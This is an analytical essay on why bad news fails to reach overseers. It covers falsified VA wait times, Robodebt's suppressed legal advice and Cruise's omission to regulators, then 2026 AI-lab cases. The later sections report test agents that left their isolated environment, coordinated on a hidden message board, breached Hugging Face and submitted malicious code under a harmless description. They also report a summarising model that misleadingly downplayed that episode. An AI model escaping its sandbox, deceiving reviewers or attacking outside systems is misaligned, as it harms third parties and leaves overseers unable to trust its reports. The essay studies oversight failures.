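The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, wanted patients to get appointments within 14 days and wrote this target into employees' performance contracts. In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments in Phoenix, Arizona. The VA Office of Inspector General interviewed schedulers, examined more than a million emails, and published its *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) that August. It found 28 patients who had clinically significant delays, six of whom died, but could not conclude that the delays caused the deaths.

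Schedulers could meet the target without getting anyone seen sooner, because they entered the date from which the computer counted the wait. For an existing patient, this was the date the patient wanted to be seen. In a later investigation, a scheduler told the VA Office of Inspector General (2016) that when a patient wanted 1 June and the first free appointment was on 6 June, she would have to enter 6 June as the date the patient wanted. The five-day wait was then recorded as zero days.

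A new patient's recorded wait began only when a scheduler created the appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list. Suppose a veteran calls on 1 March. The scheduler prints out his details and keeps them in a drawer until 10 May, when she books him for 20 May. He waits 80 days, but his recorded wait is 10 days.

In Phoenix, 30 of 40 schedulers and supervisors said they based the "desired" date on what was available. Twenty-eight of 55 staff had made or received printouts, and one scheduler had about 200 in April 2013. The inspectors found about 1,400 veterans on the official list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

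The inspectors then sampled appointments and looked in the records for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. Sharon Helman, the hospital's director, had claimed that 50% of new patients got a primary care appointment within 14 days. The inspectors put the figure at 16% for August 2013, the month the hospital had based its claim on, and at 13% for the whole financial year. Even these estimates are probably too high, because the samples left out veterans who were still waiting.

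### Who knew about the false waiting times

Officials at several levels of the VA knew about the practice. In April 2010 a senior official at headquarters sent a memo describing many of the tricks. The regional office found Phoenix breaking the scheduling rules in January 2012 and again in May 2013, and the hospital's executives knew what their schedulers were doing. Also in May 2013, headquarters waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the rules.

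Junior staff also objected in writing. In June 2013 an administrative assistant noticed a wall chart that gave the average wait for new patients as 36.8 days, although he knew of a veteran who had waited more than 60. He suggested checking the method before the director reported the numbers externally. In July a program analyst wrote that it was "unethical and a disservice to our Veterans" to make people wait weeks for an appointment date and call the result a success. The complaint reached Helman, and participants in an ethics meeting then recommended publishing the number of veterans on the waiting list alongside the good news. The hospital didn't, because some of its clinics were still introducing the list.

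Accurate information therefore reached people well up the hierarchy, but people's pay depended on the false figures. Helman cited hers in a self-assessment and received a 1.5% rise and a bonus of $8,495, but the VA later took both back. Doctors' pay depended partly on how soon they could offer an appointment, and one doctor who missed the goal scored 0 out of 10. At another VA facility, supervisors received a list of the schedulers who had exceeded 14 days, and schedulers changed dates to keep their names off it.

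These penalties are mild compared with a purge or the loss of a career at Nokia, and people could have wanted the money out of ambition as much as fear. The inspectors also heard from 26 current and former staff about harassment, reprisals and fear of losing their jobs, but could not substantiate these claims because most were anecdotal and second-hand. They concluded that some schedulers had manipulated dates because of pressure to meet their leaders' goals, but a scheduler could feel pressure without fearing dismissal.

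Only about 53% of the hospital's primary care schedulers had completed their mandatory training, so some may not have known they were breaking a rule. But 11 staff said they had "fixed" appointments that a report showed as waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to. Ignorance doesn't explain this very well, because a scheduler who misunderstands the rule will enter the wrong date the first time and has no reason to go back and change only the long waits.

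Helman had told supervisors in 2012 that staff at another VA facility had kept quiet about wrongdoing because they feared for their jobs, and that she didn't want that to happen in Phoenix. She asked them to speak up if she ever told anyone to break the rules. Whether or not they believed her, the Phoenix facility still reported false waiting times.

### The national audit

The VA also surveyed schedulers anonymously at hospitals and large clinics across the country. Thirteen per cent said they felt that their facility told them to record a different date from the one the veteran had requested, and schedulers at 90 clinics said the purpose was to improve performance measures (Vermont Public, 2014). The auditors cautioned that a different date could sometimes have been appropriate (Associated Press, 2014). They also called the 14-day target unattainable with the staff available.

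The question behind this 13% was about instructions, though the figure is often taken as a measure of how many schedulers lied. In Phoenix, only 10 of the 30 staff who used the wrong date said anyone had taught them to. If only those 10 had answered yes to the national question, the survey would have shown 25% in a group where 75% were entering false dates.

In a case in the files of the federal Office of Special Counsel, colleagues in Austin, Texas, trained a scheduler to "zero out" waits. When he moved to San Antonio, nobody told him to continue, but he assumed that the managers there wanted him to. He seems to have been acting out of habit, and a promise not to punish long waits might not have changed that.

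After the scandal, the VA removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts. If penalties had caused the false dates, this change should have made those dates rarer. But investigators were by then looking into 93 VA sites, which gave schedulers another good reason to stop entering false dates.

### Robodebt and the missing legal advice

Staff in Phoenix falsified a number. Officials in Australia left a legal problem out of a proposal, and the government approved a scheme that turned out to be unlawful.

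Australia bases many welfare payments on what the recipient earned each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other half. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the system counts $500 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Unless she could show otherwise, the department would demand money back.

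The Australian debt scheme known as Robodebt took more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and the government later repaid the money.

Officials had received similar advice five years earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced what happened to that advice. The table draws on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Social Services was the department responsible for welfare law and policy.

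| Date | Document | The warning at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Legal advice within Social Services | Averaged debts may not be consistent with the law |
| 16 January 2015 | Email to a deputy secretary of Social Services | Strong advice against the proposal |
| 23 January | Human Services' redraft of a brief for the minister | No mention of averaging or of a need for new law |
| 20 February | Brief that the minister signed | New law needed, but not obviously because of averaging |
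| 25 March | Proposal to a Cabinet committee | "No change to how income is assessed" |

Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, redrafted the brief. When Social Services sent its objections, he forwarded them to two subordinates with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". In 2014 his department had also compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% were different. The Cabinet committee approved the scheme without learning that it relied on averaging.

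In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom Holmes had referred to it in a sealed chapter (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). It found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by telling two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging. It cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who signed the brief, and Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services.

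### Misleading the Ombudsman

By the end of 2016 the public was complaining loudly, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, opened an investigation. This could have been a check on the legal question, because the Ombudsman asked to see the departments' legal advice.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. The Royal Commission found that a lawyer in her department then wrote new, incorrect advice under pressure. Social Services sent the Ombudsman both pieces of advice in one document and claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. It withheld the instructions given to the 2014 lawyers, which would have shown that this claim was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman,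 and cleared a colleague, Catherine Halbert, of corrupt conduct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) adds that Human Services also withheld documents.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law. The office had drafted a passage about the legal question but left it out, so deception doesn't fully explain the report. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission thought the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism. An outside check that misses a problem can be worse than no check, since people will cite it for years.

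### Why officials kept quiet about the law

Holmes described a public service under "intense pressure" to find savings, where the need to "just get it done" left doubts unexpressed or unheard. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed some of that pressure to Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services. It blamed her for pressing her staff to deliver the scheme within unrealistic time limits, and it listed this among the main causes of Withnell's conduct. It also blamed his branch's "profound ignorance" of welfare law.

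Neither commission identified a punishment that an official could expect for sending the legal advice upward. The Australian Public Service Commission, which ran its own inquiry into officials' conduct, wrote that "it takes a particularly courageous public servant to challenge the status quo" where leaders encourage bad practices. This implies that such a public servant has something to fear, but the commission did not say what.

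Honest misjudgement explains part of what happened. Human Services had long used averaging as a last resort when staff calculated debts by hand, and two officials who worked on the scheme believed that automating it made no difference in principle. Both commissions accepted that the two officials were sincere. The anti-corruption commission suspected that Withnell may have believed it too. If so, he may have thought he was removing a pointless objection, but he still told his colleagues something untrue about averaging.

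A wish to please the minister may explain more. Holmes was struck by the lengths to which officials would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Morrison had made clear publicly that he wanted savings, but he denied ever saying that he wanted to avoid new legislation. Every official from the two departments who gave evidence to the anti-corruption commission confirmed that he had not told them this. Much like Prendergast's yes men, they may have been acting on a wish that they only assumed he had.

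The one clear mention of fear as a motive involves fear of exposure rather than of missing a target. In the sealed chapter, Holmes found that Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief lawyer, overstated the case for averaging in 2018 because she feared exposure of her failure to give proper advice the year before. The anti-corruption commission later cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct, so this finding is weak evidence. Still, a first silence could plausibly make a second more likely, because if the team lead admits a problem late, he must also admit that he hid it.

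One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, did speak up. She wrote directly to Campbell, the head of the department, that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", but the scheme continued. The former minister Bill Shorten quotes her with admiration in *Don’t feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*. According to The New Daily (2024), the public service commissioner found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times, in part by creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. Some staff may therefore have kept quiet because warnings seemed pointless, rather than because they were afraid.

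### Cruise and the video that was meant to speak for itself

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, saying the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

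The next day Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had happened. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) then filed the firm's report with another regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

More than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders and some of the people who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Bad news had therefore reached senior leaders in less than a day, far faster than it ever did at Nokia, but Cruise did not pass it on to the officials.

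Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video of the crash and let the "video speak for itself". They assumed officials would notice the dragging and ask about it. But internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

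This kind of omission is hard to classify. Cruise's staff sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within hours of their meeting, so they did not hide the evidence. But the omission resembles sending an executive all 200 transcripts of a model's test runs without mentioning the six that matter, since the sender can tell anyone who finds the problem that it was in the transcripts all along.

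That morning, some employees who knew about the dragging did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash to regulators, and those colleagues learned of it "on the fly" while watching the video, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). When 100 people know something, each can easily assume that someone else has passed it on.

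### The law firm's explanation and the criminal charge

Quinn Emanuel found no intention to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes, mistakes in judgement, a misunderstanding of what regulators required and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news reports that their car had caused the crash, so they stressed the human driver's role and left out the rest. The clip they showed journalists stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

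The firm did not name fear as a cause, though one detail would fit that explanation. On the same day, according to Cruise employees, staff fully discussed the dragging with San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. They did not do so with the Department of Motor Vehicles, which could take away the company's permit. Staff who feared a penalty would be more open with officials who couldn't impose one. But the video also played without trouble in the city meetings, so those officials could see the dragging and ask about it, as the staff had planned.

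The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and a finding of bad judgement was much safer for them than one of deliberate concealment. The firm did not interview the regulators, who disputed Cruise's account, and could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Still, its report contains much that embarrassed Cruise, so it is unlikely to be a simple whitewash.

The criminal case does not fit easily with it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000. The record was a written report on the crash that left out the dragging (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). Prosecutors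 deferred the case under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

Different people may have been responsible for the plan for the meetings and the written report, so the plan could have been honest even if the report was dishonest. Cecilia Ziniti, who runs a legal technology company, writes that the paralegal who filed the required reports had not attended the meetings about the incident. If so, the omission may have started as a failure of process. A company's admission of intent also doesn't identify who had that intent, and General Motors may have considered $500,000 a small price for avoiding a trial. NHTSA separately required Cruise to plan how it would follow the federal order on reporting crashes, according to CarPro. Some AI developers now have similar duties to report serious incidents.

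General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). Most of the people who lost their jobs could not have been involved in the briefings. In terms of the team lead's calculation, *H* was very large, but the people who could have spoken up did not act as if they expected to bear it.

The engineer Dan Luu argues that the conduct the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than that of most large ones. He compares these companies with industries in which mistakes kill people. If he is right, an AI company could repeat Cruise's mistake without anyone there feeling threatened, because its staff would regard showing a full video without explaining it as ordinary good behaviour.

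### What the three cases have in common

| | Veterans Affairs | Robodebt | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew | Recorded waits were far too short | Averaging probably needed a new law | The car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Highest level that knew | Officials at headquarters knew of the false scheduling | Senior officials in both departments | The company's leaders |
| Where it stopped | The performance figures | The Cabinet proposal, then the reply to the Ombudsman | Briefings and a written report to regulators |
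| Likely cost of candour | Lower pay, a name on a list | Displeased superiors, lost savings | Blame for the crash, perhaps the permit |
| Finding about fear | Pressure confirmed, fear of reprisal not substantiated | Pressure confirmed, no specific penalty identified | None; poor judgement and leadership |

Senior people in these cases mostly knew about the problems, or knew enough to ask, and the information stopped between them and somebody who oversaw them. No frightened junior kept it from them. This fits Downs's suspicion that top officials fear outside investigation better than it fits the idea that frightened middle managers hide problems from their superiors. It may also reflect which cases become scandals, because an inquiry is more likely when the people at the top appear to be at fault.

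Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence about punitive targets because it tied money to a numerical target, and an independent estimate showed how inaccurate the reports were. Robodebt had a savings goal and a deadline, but no official is known to have faced a penalty that depended on the wording of the proposal. Cruise had no comparable target.

The Royal Commission recommended that any legal advice about whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal to Cabinet. This remedy works whatever an official's motive for hiding the advice, because the official would have to remove a required document, which is much riskier than softening a sentence. The government had adopted the rule by February 2026.

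### Why inquiries rarely establish fear

Investigators rely heavily on documents, but frightened people seldom write down their fears. An email may record an instruction to "fix" an appointment, but not what the scheduler thought would happen if she refused. The inspectors in Phoenix rightly discounted second-hand accounts of reprisals, but the people with first-hand accounts had the most to lose by giving them. The inspectors' failure to substantiate the claims is therefore only weak evidence that staff were not afraid.

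Hindsight also makes the case hard to judge. Morrison had earlier signed a brief that mentioned new legislation, so Holmes thought he might have known the Cabinet proposal was misleading, or might have chosen not to ask. Morrison rejected her findings. The anti-corruption commission examined how ministers had worked in those weeks. Morrison had 51 proposals in that budget, the committee met for four to six hours at a time, and its members relied on summaries by the Department of Finance. A minister who read the brief and the proposal a month apart could have missed the contradiction between them, though it is obvious to anyone who knows how Robodebt ended. Overload may have affected the person receiving the report as well as the people who wrote it.

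Legal risk can also shape what witnesses say. Campbell told the Royal Commission that her failure to correct the proposal was an "oversight", an explanation that Holmes rejected, according to The Northern Daily Leader. Anyone who might face charges has good reason to describe their silence as a mistake, and a junior employee has as much reason to blame pressure from above. Legal protection can make people more candid. The anti-corruption commission obtained "key admissions" that gave the public a fuller account of what Withnell and Wilson had done. Those admissions were inadmissible in criminal court, which is partly why the commission did not refer either of them for prosecution. Companies that investigate themselves have their own reasons to be defensive, so OpenAI's 2026 incident report needs the same caution as Quinn Emanuel's.

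An inquiry that must decide whether named people broke the rules will learn most about those people. The anti-corruption commission had to judge whether six individuals were corrupt, and it stressed that serious maladministration is usually not corruption. It could establish that Withnell lied to two colleagues, but it had no reason to count the officials who had doubts and said nothing, or to ask each of them why.

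The VA's audit came closest to doing this, because auditors questioned schedulers anonymously across the country. They asked whether schedulers felt they had been told to enter a false date. They could also have asked what schedulers thought would happen to them if they entered the true one.

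## Evidence from AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 staff at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft inflated their use of AI tools, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, so a company can measure an employee's AI use by counting tokens. Internal leaderboards ranked employees by usage. The companies said that usage did not affect performance appraisals, but staff feared that it did. Amazon later closed its leaderboard.

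An employee can raise his count without lying. He might tell an agent to summarise every file in an abandoned project, ignore the summaries and have the agent repeat the work the next morning. The count would be accurate, and a back-check would confirm it. It would mislead an executive only if she took it as a measure of useful work. The sales unit that den Nieuwenboer and her colleagues observed defeated checks in much the same way.

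The companies' assurances may not have helped much, since an employee acts on what she believes, and it takes a lot of trust to believe that a company won't judge people by a number it uses to rank them. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that nobody will look at her usage before the next round of layoffs. Pointless usage takes her five minutes a week and the company pays for it, so even a 5% chance that it could save her job is reason enough to do it.

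Ambition could also explain tokenmaxxing. But an ambitious employee wants to be near the top of the ranking, while a frightened one mainly wants to avoid the bottom and can stop once she is safely in the middle. A company could therefore check its logs for people whose usage jumps to an average level and stays there. A fall in usage after the ranking is closed would not show which motive had mattered more, because employees could no longer be shamed or admired for their rank.

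Hanchung Lee's April 2026 essay *The AI Great Leap Forward* compares the corporate push for AI with Mao's campaign, because in both cases superiors wanted a large number and subordinates competed to supply it. But the comparison fails on what made the Leap deadly, which was that false harvest reports deprived villagers of food. The AI tokens are actually used, and wasting them mostly costs money. Amazon also closed its ranking, whereas Mao purged his defence minister for criticising the harvest figures.

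### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Nobody uses token counts to decide whether a model is safe, so tokenmaxxing is only indirect evidence about safety reports. A more relevant case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and were supposed to be isolated from the internet.

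OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident includes several occasions on which staff saw signs of trouble before the breach.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's timeline lists no response |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
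| 5 July | After a shared software service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance | The company blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's developer about one of them |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

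OpenAI's agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July. It acknowledged in its report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

At least two groups of staff had noticed the message board before 5 July, but the people who led the response that day didn't know it existed. They treated the crash as a security problem and repaired the weaknesses they could see. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the service wiped the message board only as a side effect, and the agents soon made another. If the leaders had known that agents had been coordinating since May, they would have had a reason to ask why, and perhaps to keep the tests off until someone had an answer.

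OpenAI's report therefore shows that escalation failed, but not that anyone was afraid. It does not describe anyone withholding a warning to avoid a penalty, or mention any target that the on-call staff would have missed by stopping the run.

Unclear thresholds explain the failure better. OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it has since begun writing rules for when to escalate such behaviour and who can halt a test. An engineer on call in June may not have known whether he was allowed to stop another team's work. He was also looking at a hacking test, where an alert that would have been alarming on an office network could easily have seemed normal.

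The staff who gave the advice of 27 June investigated, reached a conclusion and told someone, so this was also not a case of silence. They may simply have been wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as both missing signs and failing to act on them. In June it failed to act on something that responders had already found, and in July it probably missed the significance of the board.

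Fear could still have played a part that the report doesn't mention. If an engineer stops an expensive run over a false alarm, everyone will know the mistake was his, but if he lets the run continue and it goes badly, he can share the blame with whoever built the test.

The company moved much faster later in July. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the link with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, although this news was far more embarrassing than anything in June. The speed does not show that staff were unafraid to pass on bad news, because by then hiding it would have been nearly hopeless. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and its own investigation had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems. In the team lead's calculation, *q*, the chance of discovery, was close to 1, so even a frightened person would have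 reported the problem.

OpenAI argues that the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such a monitor bypasses any human who might soften the finding. But an automated alert reached people on 27 June, and they decided to let the run continue.

The report is also OpenAI's own account, and the company had legal reasons to word it carefully. According to Axios, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident in the week it published the report, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. OpenAI says the report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. The sentence about what the leaders did not know in July does not explain why nobody had told them.

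Some of the report's omissions look worse than they are. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report leaves out the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. But OpenAI quoted several of the agents' messages in a summary published the same day as the report, so it was not hiding that kind of material. The report also leaves out the exact instructions that researchers gave the agents, which could have helped outsiders judge how much of the behaviour to blame on the people who set up the test.

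### Warnings that reached the top

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

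These emails are stronger evidence than the memories of Nokia's managers, because the employees wrote them before anyone knew the outcome and the newspaper's reporters saw them. But they don't show misreporting, because the executives heard the warning and overruled it to keep to the schedule.

The employees had warned the executives about weak monitoring in general but had not told them about the message board, so the emails are consistent with OpenAI's statement that the leaders of the July response did not know about it. But if the executives had listened, the company might have had better monitoring when the agents began to misbehave.

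The emails also show that at least two people were willing to give the company's leaders unwelcome news. They may have been unusually brave, or senior enough to feel safe. Colleagues who heard about the reply could have concluded that such emails achieve nothing. An engineer on call in June who knew that executives wanted the tests to continue had a reason to leave the run alone, even if nobody had threatened him.

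Wired's August 2026 article *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, which drew on interviews with staff, blamed competitive pressure. This differs from fear of punishment, because a researcher who believes a rival company will release its model first may rush a test even if her own job is safe. But according to Vuori and Huy, competitive pressure on Nokia's top managers led people below them to fear their bosses. The same could happen at an AI company, so an interviewee who says "competition" might mean either the rivalry itself or fear of a boss. Like Nokia's managers, OpenAI's staff were also explaining a failure after it had happened, and competition is a comfortable explanation because it doesn't single anyone out for blame.

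### The limits on METR's investigation

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. Their 91-page report revealed much that OpenAI had not, including that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

That period covers most of the attack but almost none of the human decisions that came before it. It begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff who let the run continue in June and the leaders who missed its significance on 5 and 6 July. METR and Redwood were also studying how the models behaved, so even with a longer period they might have had little to say about why people did not escalate.

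OpenAI planned for the investigators, METR and Redwood, to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice when they needed more data. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away afterward. METR and Redwood called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

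In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to OpenAI suggesting that the company may have limited the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than it had acknowledged. METR was more generous, thanking OpenAI for conversations with staff and for about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and calling this "an excellent precedent". Both reactions are reasonable. No law firm or inspector in the earlier cases had anything like a record of the culprits' thoughts. But METR also needs OpenAI's permission to investigate the next incident, which gives it a reason to be polite. An outside investigator in this position is an intermediary too, although METR did publish much that was unfavorable to OpenAI.

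In the same investigation, a report also became milder without a frightened person being involved. There was too much material to read, so METR and Redwood had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models analyse much of it. One of the agents had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised this episode did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive, and METR and Redwood called its analysis substantially misleading. They had no specific evidence that the model had done this on purpose. If a model had summarised the tester's 200 transcripts in this way before they reached the team lead, he might not have seen anything to soften.

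### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured documents that argue a system is safe enough to train or use.

OpenAI first said publicly that the three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). According to NPR, it later said that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC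 News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the details of any violation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

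Korbak said a manager told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In the letter, the three argued that the company was still developing its policies on such communication during the investigation. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, which he could hardly do without talking to people outside OpenAI. He said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

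Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. If this account is accurate and the incident was the main reason for her dismissal, OpenAI punished a mistake that she had reported herself, which gives her colleagues a strong reason to hide their own. But OpenAI says there was more than one violation, and outsiders cannot check this.

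Neither side is neutral. The three had lost their jobs and had reputations to defend, and they may not know everything the company found. OpenAI was facing questions about its safety record and was unlikely to admit to firing people for raising concerns. It may also have had legal or privacy reasons not to publish its evidence, and companies do need to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. NPR reports that in an internal memo, a research leader at OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

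The letter also contains evidence against fear as an explanation for the summer's failures. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing the development of the most advanced AI, which NPR dates to July. Praising the old culture did make the dismissals look worse, and signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling an executive that your own team's test has gone wrong. Still, if angry former employees who had worked on the investigation thought fear had kept people quiet in May and June, they would probably have mentioned it.

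### Why a dismissal can silence others

A dismissal can frighten colleagues even if the company had a good reason for it, because they have to guess the reason. Suppose a tester is deciding whether to talk frankly to an outside assessor. Her average loss from keeping quiet is 6, the same as the team lead's at the start of the economists' model, and her loss from being fired would be 200. Before the dismissals, she thinks there is a 1% chance that a frank conversation will get her fired. Her expected loss from speaking, *A*, is therefore 2, which is less than 6, so she speaks.

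After the dismissals, she still thinks there is a 75% chance that the company is telling the truth, which would leave her risk at 1%, but she sees a 25% chance that it now punishes frankness, which would make her risk 20%. Her overall risk is therefore 5.75%, and *A* rises to 11.5. She keeps quiet, even though she thinks the company is probably telling the truth.

A vague explanation makes this worse. If OpenAI had named the rule each person broke, the tester could have followed it and kept talking. When she knows only that people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs over "sensitive information", her safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether, even in conversations the company wants her to have. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" and asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside organisations.

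The best measured evidence that punishing some people silences others is He and Wu's study of Chinese counties. Officials there seem to have learned from a purge which subject was dangerous. If OpenAI's staff reacted the same way, they might become more careful about METR but remain willing to complain about a bug. However, the purge's effect on false claims was small and uncertain, even where critics faced labour camps. The effect might be much weaker at OpenAI, because an AI researcher who loses her job can probably find another.

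The evidence from OpenAI is thin. The three former employees said colleagues were afraid, but this is second-hand, like the accounts of reprisals in Phoenix that inspectors could not substantiate. According to Forlini, Wang also wrote publicly that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Wang meant this as a warning about the company, but a colleague who believed it would have had another reason to keep quiet.

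In the letter, the three worried, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI instead included METR among its embedded assessors in November, but that doesn't show how freely staff will talk to the assessors.

### The GPT-4o testers

In an earlier case at OpenAI, testers did speak up. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but withdrew the new version within days because it flattered and agreed with people too readily. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the results of automated tests and user trials looked good. In May 2025 it admitted that this had been the wrong decision.

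The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who gave more weight to numbers showing that users liked the update. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for flattery, so the testers had only their impressions to support their doubts. Protecting them from punishment would not have helped, because they had already spoken. They needed a way for a doubt like "it feels off" to delay a launch, such as an extra week of testing whenever several experts share it.

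OpenAI's account deserves more trust than most things a company writes about itself, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored. OpenAI may still have left out other warnings, and an account in which testers speak freely and managers learn from a mistake is more flattering than one in which testers had given up. The account also can't show whether those testers spoke as readily the next time.

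### Questions these records leave open

Judging whether fear affected reporting at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 depends mostly on evidence about two small groups. The first is the team that saw forbidden internet access in late May. Its members may have told a manager who did nothing, told the wrong department, or thought the problem too minor to mention, and their messages from that week would probably show which. The second is the staff on call on 27 June, whose messages might show whether anyone mentioned the release schedule before advising that the run could continue.

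A written record would also let someone independent compare what the three dismissed researchers shared with the rules in force on the day they shared it. That would establish whether OpenAI had a legitimate reason to dismiss them, but not whether their colleagues were frightened, because the colleagues have never seen those documents either.

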